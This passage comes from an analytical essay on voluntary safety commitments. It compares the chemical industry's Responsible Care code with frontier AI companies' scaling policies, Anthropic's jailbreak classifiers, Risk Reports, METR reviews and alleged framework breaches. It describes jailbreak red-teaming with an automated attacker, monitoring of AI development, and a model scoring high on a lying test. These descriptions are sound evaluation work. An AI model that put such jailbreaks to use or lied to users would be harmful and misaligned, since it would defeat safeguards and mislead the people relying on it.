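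The data fit moral hazard better than adverse selection. In Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's earlier sample, 89 per cent of members' plants belonged to companies that were in the trade association before the code began, so those companies can't have joined to hide behind it. King and Lenox also found no rush of dirty companies to join after 1990. Most of the weak performers were probably already members and did little in response to the code.

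Membership did protect the industry's reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) studied share prices after 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. Between Bhopal and the code, an accident at one company reduced the share prices of other companies in the same business by about 1.1 per cent. Once the code was in force, the loss was negligible, because accidents at member companies did less harm to other companies' share prices. Barnett and King think the reason was communication, such as plant tours and meetings with local officials. If so, the association improved the industry's reputation without the pollution cuts that were supposed to earn it.

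For contrast, King and Lenox point to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies set up after the Three Mile Island accident. It has twice reported its findings on a plant to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox suspect that voluntary codes need penalties from well-informed outsiders. The certification studies suggest that those outsiders also need a performance standard to enforce.

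### What the comparison could have missed

Non-members may have learned from the code too. *Public Voluntary Programs Reconsidered* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2007) argues that as useful information spreads, even a successful programme may show no gap between participants and non-participants. *Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs with Spillover Effects* (Zhou, Bi and Segerson, 2020) used data from the EPA's voluntary 33/50 Program and found that ignoring this spread can lead to serious underestimates of a programme's effect.

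Gamper-Rabindran and Finger reply that members, who share their best practices with each other, should have learned the most. This is a good answer if only knowledge spread, but pressure may have spread too. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have turned campaigners' attention to companies outside it, which would explain why non-members improved faster after 1990. The studies can't rule this out, though tighter air pollution law could also be a cause.

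A comparison of members with non-members also can't detect an effect on legislation. The association adopted the code partly because it expected stricter regulation. If the code delayed a law, members and non-members alike avoided that law during the delay, so the gap between them need not have changed. Whether the delay was good would depend on the law. The growth in legal coverage from 13 to 75 per cent shows at least that the code didn't prevent regulation for long.

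Factories report their own emissions, and members may have done so more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than non-members with the same emissions. The inventory doesn't record how much each plant produces, so researchers used the number of workers as a rough substitute. King and Lenox filled gaps in the early workforce figures with a production ratio that plants report, but Gamper-Rabindran and Finger warn that a plant whose output fell by 20 per cent might enter the ratio as 0.8, 8 or 80.

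### What frontier AI has and lacks

Despite these problems, researchers could judge Responsible Care without relying on the association's own account, but they have much less evidence for making a similar judgment about frontier AI.

| What the studies needed | Chemical industry | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A public measure of results that the code's backers don't control | Yearly emissions reports that the law requires from members and non-members alike | No comparable yearly figure for harm or near misses at each company |
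| Many companies | About 1,500 | A handful |
| Members and non-members at the same time | 130 members in 1990 | Anthropic's main rivals adopted similar frameworks within months |
| About a decade of data | Ten years, three of them before the code | Just over three years since the first framework |

AI evaluators have public, dated promises that outsiders can grade, and test results from organisations such as METR. But those tests measure dangerous abilities, not harm, and a very capable model may have good safeguards. King and Lenox had a similar problem and used routine emissions, because serious accidents were too rare to reveal much about any one company. The disasters that AI safety frameworks are meant to prevent are rarer still. A useful measure for AI might be how often a standard set of attacks gets past each company's safeguards. New legal duties on developers may eventually produce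 such data, but with so few companies, one unusually careful or careless developer could still determine the result.

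## Anthropic's policy and Anthropic's own safeguards

Anthropic is the obvious company to examine for effects of responsible scaling because it issued the first such policy and logs every revision in public. Holden Karnofsky made Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) his main job there in January 2025. In February 2026 he credited it with making the company's models harder to misuse for chemical and biological weapons. He was less sure about its effect on security, and he thought its higher requirements had begun to create bad incentives.

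### From a written standard to working filters

Karnofsky's best example concerns jailbreaks, prompts written to get a model past its safeguards. Under the RSP, Anthropic had to meet the ASL-3 standard before releasing any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training produce a chemical or biological weapon. The standard required, among other things, that such a model be hard to jailbreak.

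Anthropic published its plan in October 2024. Staff would adjust the safeguards to the customer, so that a vetted safety tester could work with fewer restrictions. Classifiers, separate AI models trained to recognise dangerous content, would check each prompt, and each answer as the main model produced it. Afterwards, another model that needs little compute would scan the conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger model. Staff would also look for new jailbreaks and patch them quickly.

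According to Karnofsky, researchers prioritized the main filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, largely because the RSP created pressure to resist jailbreaks. Inventing the filters was the smaller part of the job. Engineers had to build them into Anthropic's products and keep them working as those products changed, without making the products slow or expensive. Staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partners offering Claude on other platforms ran the same filters. The people involved reported to different managers, had other priorities and didn't all agree about the danger.

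The RSP gave Anthropic's teams a shared target and someone to coordinate the work. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance with the policy, tracked decisions across the company that might weaken the filters and met regularly with staff from many departments. Karnofsky thinks that without this shared target and coordination, some teams would have cared about jailbreaks and others wouldn't, and the models would have ended up poorly protected because so many things have to go right at once.

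Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, and published a report describing them. It had no proof that the model was dangerous, but under the RSP it was enough that staff could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. By Karnofsky's account, a company that waited for compelling evidence of high risk before adding filters would still have been waiting more than nine months later. A very cautious company might have acted without a rule, but the RSP put the burden of proof in advance on those who claimed the risk was low, and this is probably its most distinctive contribution.

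### How far to trust the insider account

Karnofsky has a stake in this account. He helped METR develop the idea of RSPs, and in February 2026 he was defending a rewrite of Anthropic's policy that he had led. Crediting the old policy with results makes his earlier work look good. But he was also arguing for replacing much of that policy, which gave him a reason to play down its successes, and he volunteered that he was unsure whether resisting jailbreaks had been worth the effort. He also described specific work that many colleagues could contradict. His account is therefore better evidence than a press release in which a company credits its own framework.

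This account is still mostly Karnofsky's. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic also says the RSP was a "forcing function" for the ASL-3 protections, but the Roadmap is hardly an independent source because it came out of the rewrite that Karnofsky led.

The order of events fits his claim. Anthropic introduced ASL-3 in September 2023, published its plan for the safeguards in October 2024 and activated them in May 2025. This is a hoop test, so passing it shows only that the claim could still be true. A smoking gun would be an internal record from the time, such as minutes showing that managers wanted to release Opus 4 without the filters and that the Responsible Scaling Officer refused because of the RSP. A budget request that won money for classifiers only after its author cited ASL-3 would be nearly as strong evidence, but no record of either kind is public.

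The main rival explanation is that Anthropic's founders wanted strong safeguards anyway. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the company's founding idea was to develop safeguards against misuse, publish them and get competitors to match them. As Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei has his own reasons to tell the story this way. But if he is right, the founders' concern about misuse is a confounder, because it could have produced both the policy and the filters. Karnofsky's account partly answers this by arguing that good intentions at the top don't get many busy teams to work together. That is a good argument that the RSP made the filters stronger, but a weaker one that Anthropic would have had no filters without it.

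Competitors' behaviour might help to separate the two explanations. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it switched on stronger safeguards against biological misuse, two months after Anthropic did. This suggests that Anthropic might have added something similar within months even without an RSP. However, OpenAI was following its own safety framework, which it had adopted after Anthropic adopted the RSP. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, count 11 other companies with similar frameworks and say that many modelled theirs on Anthropic's. OpenAI's safeguards may therefore be another effect of responsible scaling, in which case they don't show what would have happened without it. A developer with equally capable models and no framework would be a much better comparison. If such a company had built equally strong safeguards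 by the summer of 2025, the RSP would deserve little credit for Anthropic's.

Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have reached its level of protection without "something very much like the RSP". Most of what he describes is internal coordination, for which a private company-wide target and an officer to enforce it might have been enough. The original theory was instead that companies would build safeguards to avoid the embarrassment of missing a public standard. The evidence makes it likely that a written standard improved Anthropic's filters, but it is much less clear whether the standard had to be public.

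### Security, and requirements out of reach

ASL-3 also covered the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its maker's filters. Karnofsky says the RSP spurred work on security and led Anthropic to invest in limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Weights take up so much storage that copying them under such a limit would take a long time, which gives the company a chance to notice.

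He thinks these limits were a reasonable bet. But he worries that focusing on weights drew effort away from many small, dull repairs that would have made the company more secure against all sorts of attacks. If so, the policy changed what Anthropic's staff did but may not have made the company safer overall.

Staff also disagreed about what the security standard required. Some thought that even a skilled employee with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, while others thought the bar was lower. Anthropic settled this in version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company activated ASL-3. Until then, the only insiders it had explicitly excluded from the threats it had to protect against were highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, a revision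 Anthropic called minor. Karnofsky argues, perhaps rightly, that the higher bar was unrealistic in the time available, but Anthropic still narrowed the standard just before it had to say that it had met it.

The levels above ASL-3 caused more trouble. Anthropic had not defined them in much detail, but staff generally understood that these levels would require protecting the weights from state-backed attackers. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or releasing models only in very limited settings.

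The urgency that had driven the work on ASL-3 disappeared. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste money, or they could improve security gradually and hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic also had a reason to avoid finding that its models had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

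By the time of the rewrite, Anthropic was already judging its own models against a threshold that it had strong reasons not to cross. On 10 February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, the threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Crossing it would have obliged the company to explain how it had reduced the risk of models pursuing harmful goals of their own. Anthropic admitted that ruling this threshold out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later it removed the threshold from the policy and kept only a higher one, a doubling of the speed of AI progress. That doesn't prove that anyone distorted the assessment, and Anthropic still wrote a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

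### Nine versions in three years

Anthropic has revised the policy eight times.

| Version | In effect from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Sets up AI Safety Levels and the promise to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Doubles the interval between tests to six months; makes it easier to relax safeguards if competitors lack them |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; splits the AI research threshold in two |
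| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excludes more insiders from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the implied promise to pause; adds Roadmaps and Risk Reports |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | 2 April to 8 July 2026 | Revise the thresholds for AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons; give outside trustees a role in choosing reviewers |

Version 3.4 was still the current one when Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December 2026.

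When Anthropic released version 2.0 of the policy, it admitted several lapses. It had finished its latest tests three days late and replaced a test named in the policy without updating the text. Some tests had left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, the tests had not been good enough to establish the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

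These lapses were small, and Anthropic found them by checking its conduct against its own rules, so someone there was taking the rules seriously. But Anthropic responded partly by relaxing them. For example, it lengthened the testing interval, arguing that rushed tests were worse. That is a sensible reason, but an outside regulator would probably have asked for tests that were both on time and done well.

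The promise to pause had also weakened before 2026. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund note that version 2.0 set a much lower bar for doing so. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If it did, it would also press the American government to act.

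Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opens with the original pledge about dangerous models. In version 3.0, Anthropic removed the pledge and divided its safeguards into two lists. The first contains what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do, including keeping its ASL-3 protections. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will follow only under certain conditions. Security strong enough to stop theft by a state moved to the second list. Williams and Freund say Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it might weaken if others fell short, but now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if others do the same or if it has a clear lead.

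### Did the policy fail?

Critics saw the rewrite as proof that the RSP had never really bound the company. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that Anthropic had "almost no meaningful commitments at all" left on releasing models. He objected that Anthropic promises to argue that a model is safe, then decides for itself whether the argument is good enough. Another critic, who had talked to Anthropic employees about the old policy over several years, wrote that they had not described it as depending on what other companies did.

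The timing supports the critics. Anthropic says it made the change because if a careful developer stopped while others raced ahead, the least careful would set the pace, which could leave the world less safe. Yet Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen", so the company gave up the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

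Karnofsky doesn't regret dropping the promise. He thinks there may be a long period in which a company can't show either that its models are safe or that they are dangerous. A company that paused during that period would mostly look like it was raising a false alarm, and its competitors would carry on. He also thinks that rigid promises about a fast-changing field can force a company to do the wrong thing. Staff who find a rule unreasonable will follow its wording but neglect its purpose.

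Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the rewrite but came to view it more favourably. As they see it, Anthropic could keep its promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly. They prefer the last option, partly because a company relying on the escape clause would be tempted to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

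Williams and Freund still see losses from Anthropic's decision. A pause would have shown that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and shown it more strongly than any report could. Other companies may use the decision as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding any new disclosures. Williams and Freund also argue that if the problem is that no company can safely stop alone, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

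The rewrite is evidence both that the policy influenced Anthropic and that its influence was limited. Karnofsky spent about a year pressing for the rewrite, which he would have had little reason to do if the old policy had no effect on the company. But when the policy seemed likely to become very burdensome, Anthropic changed it. It is reasonable to believe that the RSP moved people and money towards safeguards that the company could manage. There is no comparable evidence that it would have stopped Anthropic from releasing a model the company badly wanted to release.

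Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026. The old promise can't have required the pause, because the company had dropped it nine months earlier.

### Goals with dates

Anthropic now publishes goals with target dates in place of the stricter promises. It says the goals are "not hard commitments" but that it will grade its progress in public. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording of goals that the company has completed or changed. The table gives Anthropic's own reports as of 19 October 2026.

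| Goal | Original target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished 29 March |
| Policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Met by 8 July |
| Check that training and behaviour match Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired after partial progress |
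| Find jailbreaks better than outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Met early, on 6 October |
| Investigate attacks with little or no human help | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Monitor all critical AI development inside the company | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Improve security across the board | 1 July 2027 | Open |

The jailbreak goal is the best example of a checkable promise. In February 2026 Anthropic said it wanted an internal method at least as good as the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. It was only moderately confident of success. Its engineers built an automated attacker and tried it on eight questions against three generations of the filters for biological weapons. The attacker beat the best human attempt in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, whereas the bounties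 had taken weeks or months. Anthropic judged the result itself, but it had described the test eight months earlier, so it couldn't easily choose a flattering measure afterwards.

Other results are harder to grade. One security project was to model how Anthropic would work under extreme precautions, such as networks cut off from the outside world. In May the company postponed the first phase's deadline from 15 May to 30 September to free staff for more basic security improvements. In October it said it had "broadly achieved" the goal, although it had done little on physical security, which the original description included.

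Anthropic did less well on its goal concerning Claude's Constitution, the document that describes how it wants Claude to behave. It checked a sample of its training data against the Constitution, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and ended routine checks. It also tested its arguments that its models were safe less extensively than it had intended. Anthropic retired the goal, though an outside grader would probably have called it partly missed.

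A completed goal isn't necessarily an effect of the Roadmap. Anthropic was highly confident from the start that it would finish the data report and begin the security projects, so it may well have done both without publishing a date. After the data report, it chose not to set another dated goal, saying "other internal processes" would provide enough pressure without one. The goals most likely to show an effect are the difficult ones still open in December 2026, particularly monitoring all critical AI development inside the company, which requires many departments to cooperate as they did on ASL-3.

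### Risk Reports and their reviewers

Under version 3.0, Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers Anthropic's released models and any unreleased ones that add significant risk, and it explains why the company decided to go ahead. Williams and Freund say that no other leading developer does this in a structured way, though some of the content overlaps with what Californian and European rules require. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came out four months before version 3.0, so Anthropic had already tried this kind of reporting before the policy made it regular.

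The second Risk Report, published in August 2026, disclosed a problem with the classifiers, the RSP's best-documented achievement. According to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had failed to notice a gap in them for eleven months. The company also raised its estimate of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than "low". Karnofsky may still be right that the RSP got the classifiers built, but an evaluator can't assume that they protected people the whole time just because they were switched on.

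The reports deserve some credit for the fact that outsiders know about the gap at all. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of them, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he wrote that he had been wrong and that Anthropic was revealing a lot that it didn't have to, including some alarming things. His change of mind carries more weight than a supporter's praise would, though he was assuming that the company had not left out the worst.

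Version 3.0 required independent review only if a model was extremely capable and Anthropic had significantly redacted the report. Anthropic has allowed more review than that. METR examined the first Risk Report's section on automated research, which covers the danger of AI systems speeding up AI development. In May, METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to change the public version of the report as the updated review anticipated.

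METR's next two reviews covered the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight because they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it but did neither.

METR had much better access for the section on automated research, including extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a stock market filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected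 from future models (quoted in Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). If the July models had crossed the threshold, the company was almost four months late in recognising it. Anthropic had rewritten its thresholds in February, but this had not solved the problem of deciding when a model has reached one.

Outsiders can't easily settle the matter. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers were free to publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said this was confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern if the speed of AI progress is the danger. But the redactions mean readers have to take much of METR's judgement on trust, and METR reports that even the people who saw the evidence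 were unsure how to interpret it.

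## Checking whether AI companies kept their promises

People who want to show that responsible scaling spread beyond Anthropic usually count adopters. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising governments to publish and follow safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the French non-profit SaferAI, found 12 published frameworks.

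Only ten of the 16 original signatories had published a framework. The total of 12 also includes Magic and Nvidia, which were not among the original 16, so dividing 12 by 16 overstates the success rate. Stelling and colleagues name six companies that made the promise but published no framework, including the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu. They put IBM and Samsung, which both signed in Seoul, on neither list. Anthropic had published its framework eight months before the summit, so the Seoul commitments can't have caused it.

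A signature is also only an output. To find out whether anything changed, an evaluator has to check what the company committed to do and whether it did it. Researchers have studied both, and their findings are less encouraging than the number of adopters.

### The White House commitments

A slightly different group of sixteen companies also made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Seven, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed in July 2023. Eight more signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to protect their model weights, label AI-generated audio and images, and red-team their models, which means attacking their own models to find dangerous behaviour.

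In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. Two team members independently scored every company on every indicator, using documents the companies had released by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people scoring by coin toss would agree half the time, so 76 per cent is not especially high. The team blamed much of the disagreement on vague wording in the commitments.

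The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 points (83 per cent), followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent. Apple did worst, with 13 per cent. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and those that signed in September averaged 45 per cent. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better. The same selection problem complicated the studies of the chemical industry's code, and here there are no scores for non-signatories to compare against.

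Some of the high scores mean little. Companies averaged 92 per cent on labelling AI-made content, but half of them made no audio or image models and got most of their points for that reason. Companies that made such models averaged 84 per cent, which is still good. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum for sharing safety information because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government.

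Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17 per cent, while its results give 22.9 per cent. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which has full marks in the score table but is listed in the introduction among 11 companies with zero. Because one company can move an average by about six points, small differences between the commitments' averages deserve little attention. The next lowest average was 34 per cent, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws.

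A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public proof. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company that guards its weights well but doesn't say how gets the same zero as one that hardly guards them. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security in particular. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that at least one company had disclosed enough to satisfy each of the security indicators, so the others could probably say more.

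The scores can also be too generous, because the team gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other actions worked against them. For instance, Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The team also ignored leaks and press reports. The 53 per cent is therefore best read as the share of promises for which companies offered some public evidence, which could be higher or lower than the share they kept.

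Wang and colleagues want companies to report regularly on what they did about each promise. Anthropic already keeps a public page that matches its commitments to its actions, such as letting METR and the UK AI Security Institute test its models. The page makes an evaluator's job much easier, though Anthropic chooses what to put on it.

### Promises too vague to break

Stelling and colleagues assessed what the 12 published frameworks commit companies to, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance (who makes decisions and who checks them). The researchers scored each framework on each criterion from 0 per cent, if the company didn't mention the subject, to 100 per cent.

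| Company | Score | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Amazon | 18% |
| OpenAI | 33% | xAI | 16% |
| G42 | 24% | Nvidia | 16% |
| Meta | 21% | Magic | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Naver | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | Cohere | 8% |

The median score was 18 per cent, measured against a benchmark from industries that have had decades to develop their practices. Stelling and colleagues call this benchmark aspirational. A more useful comparison is 54 per cent, the score a company would get by copying the best existing practice on every criterion. Most companies could therefore triple their scores without inventing anything. The study discloses that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

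The study grades only documents, so a company could score well and then ignore its framework, or score badly and be very careful in private. The frameworks' wording also makes it hard to check what companies do. Companies often write that they "may" take a step or will act "as appropriate", and none commits to a meaningful numerical standard for its safeguards, such as blocking 99 per cent of attempted jailbreaks. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders will often be unable to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

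Google DeepMind, for example, replaced a fairly checkable commitment with a vague one. Version 2.0 of its framework set one threshold at models that could substantially accelerate progress in AI research, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 removed the number and changed the comparison to "historical rates".

Suppose a reviewer later finds that a model has sped research up to 2.2 times its average pace from 2020 to 2024, but only 1.3 times its 2025 pace. Under the old wording, the reviewer could say that Google DeepMind had passed its own example of the threshold. Under the new wording, the company could choose 2025 as its historical rate and argue that 1.3 times isn't substantial. The old wording also left some room for dispute, because it said "e.g." and somebody would still have to measure the speed of research, but critics and the company would at least have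 been arguing about a measurement.

Precise promises are easier to break, so ranking companies by their known breaches can put those that made precise promises at a disadvantage. Anthropic could report that it had finished some tests three days late only because it had promised to run them at a fixed interval. A company that promises to test "regularly" has no deadline to miss. Cohere's score of 8 per cent doesn't show that it breaks promises, and it may have made very few firm promises that it could break.

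### Alleged breaches and the companies' replies

Most recorded allegations of breaches come from the Midas Project, a non-profit that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. It describes several in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Fortune (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026) also describe alleged breaches, and include OpenAI's replies.

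| Company | Commitment | What happened | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, August 2025 | Not to deploy a model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, an honesty test | A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9% | The limit didn't apply because the model was for coding |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Safeguards against misaligned behaviour once a model reaches "High" cyber ability | It rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" and released it without safeguards that clearly met the standard | The wording was "ambiguous", and the rule was meant only for models that can also work alone for long periods |
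| Google, February 2026 | New tests after a material increase in performance | It updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%, without publishing new tests | Earlier tests still applied; it later added that it had run more |
| OpenAI, June to September 2026 | A risk tier for each new model in four categories | It published no tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra | It is "confident" that it complies with the law |

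The xAI case is the easiest to judge because the company set a numerical limit, its model exceeded it, and the company explained only afterwards that coding models were exempt. Stelling and colleagues also note that xAI released Grok 4 without the usual published report on its tests, after promising to share such results.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is harder to settle. OpenAI wrote the rule and may know best what it meant, but two outside critics, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, thought the text was clear. OpenAI's interpretation also depends on the model being unable to work alone for long periods, and according to Gallagher, OpenAI has no robust way to test that. No independent body had the job of deciding who was right before the model went on sale.

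OpenAI may have left out a safety judgement that it had promised to make public when it omitted the risk tiers. The company uses two documents. Its older Preparedness Framework guides its safety decisions, and its newer Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, explains how its practices fit legal requirements. OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra under the older framework and gave it the highest rating for cyberattacks. But the tiers cover loss of human control over AI, and the Midas Project says the older framework has no assessment of that risk. The promise also matters legally because California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

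The case against Google is the weakest of the four. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think ran on a new model, but the only evidence is test scores and the release of Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later. Google says it ran further safety tests. If so, it may have kept its promise to test and only failed to publish evidence of the tests.

These cases show that companies sometimes fail to follow the wording of their promises, but not how often. A watchdog looks for broken promises and has little reason to list the kept ones. The Midas Project also sees only what companies publish, so it will miss any breach that leaves no public trace.

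The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to cover both good and bad conduct. For the July edition, seven experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause.

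The institute has campaigned for a pause since 2023, so it has a reason to be harsh about this retreat, although Anthropic admits its part in it. The overall grades are not much use for judging safety frameworks, because Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) came fifth without having published one. The institute attributes the company's rating largely to Chinese regulation.

### Letting a reviewer in

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, propose that an independent organisation examine a company's records and report whether the company followed its own framework. Such reviews are common in finance and aviation. By 2025, Anthropic and G42 had both promised them, though Anthropic's would cover only whether it followed its procedures, not whether they worked.

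The reviewer's conclusions depend on what the company lets them see. Homewood and colleagues describe four levels of access:

- *Structural* sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, show who is supposed to make decisions.
- *Procedural* sources, such as internal reports and approval emails, show whether a process exists and whether people used it.
- *Operational* sources include staff interviews and watching people do the work, which can reveal habits that nobody wrote down.
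- *Technical* sources include test results, system logs and the models themselves.

A reviewer also has to turn vague commitments into specific checks. For example, a company might promise to keep its safety case (the argument that a model is safe enough) accurate after release. The reviewer might check whether the company has put two named employees in charge of it and whether staff review the possible threats every three months. Both questions have yes-or-no answers, whereas people could argue for a long time about whether the safety case is accurate.

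In the least thorough version of the proposal, a large accounting firm reads the structural documents, and the company announces that a review took place. Outsiders would learn almost nothing from this, because a company could have excellent organisation charts and board minutes and still skip its tests. The most thorough version adds AI experts, access at all four levels, a yearly schedule and a public summary, and the company delays certain releases until it complies in the most important areas.

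Thorough reviews cost more because fees rise with the time reviewers spend. Reviews also take up the company's staff time, since managers have to negotiate the terms, lawyers supervise the release of documents, and engineers sit for interviews. Some of the expense and work is the same for a small review as for a large one, so the burden is heavier for small companies.

Giving reviewers access also creates a security risk. Homewood and colleagues describe how an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach the bank Capital One's data. Companies can reduce this risk by logging what reviewers open and keeping the most sensitive files on site. It is harder to deal with reviewers who go easy on a client because they want to be hired again, or with employees who say less in front of an outsider.

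By 2026 this kind of checking was still rare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, described outside assessments of compliance as limited and noted the lack of standardised external audits. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still listed independent verification of safety claims as a gap in regulation.

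The best outside reviews so far judge whether a company's safety argument is good enough, not whether the company kept its promises. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, said the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic could have followed every procedure in its policy and still received this verdict. For the public, the quality of the safety argument is probably more important than whether the company kept its promises.

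METR may soon be able to say more about both. *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (Neely, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and internal tools in October 2026. This is close to the operational access that Homewood and colleagues describe. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what falls into them. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

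Even an excellent reviewer can only check compliance with the rules that exist. This limited the chemical industry's auditors, and Gallagher expects it to limit auditors of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate, thinner document that the company wrote to satisfy California's law. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic follows the framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to follow.

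### Why full compliance wouldn't prove influence

Ranking companies by how fully they kept a promise can give the wrong order for how much the promise influenced them. For example, two companies might promise to have outsiders test every new model. The first already did this and carries on, so its compliance is 100 per cent. The second used to have one model in ten tested and now has six in ten tested, so its compliance is 60 per cent. The promise changed nothing at the first company, but at the second it may have led to tests of half the models that would not otherwise have happened.

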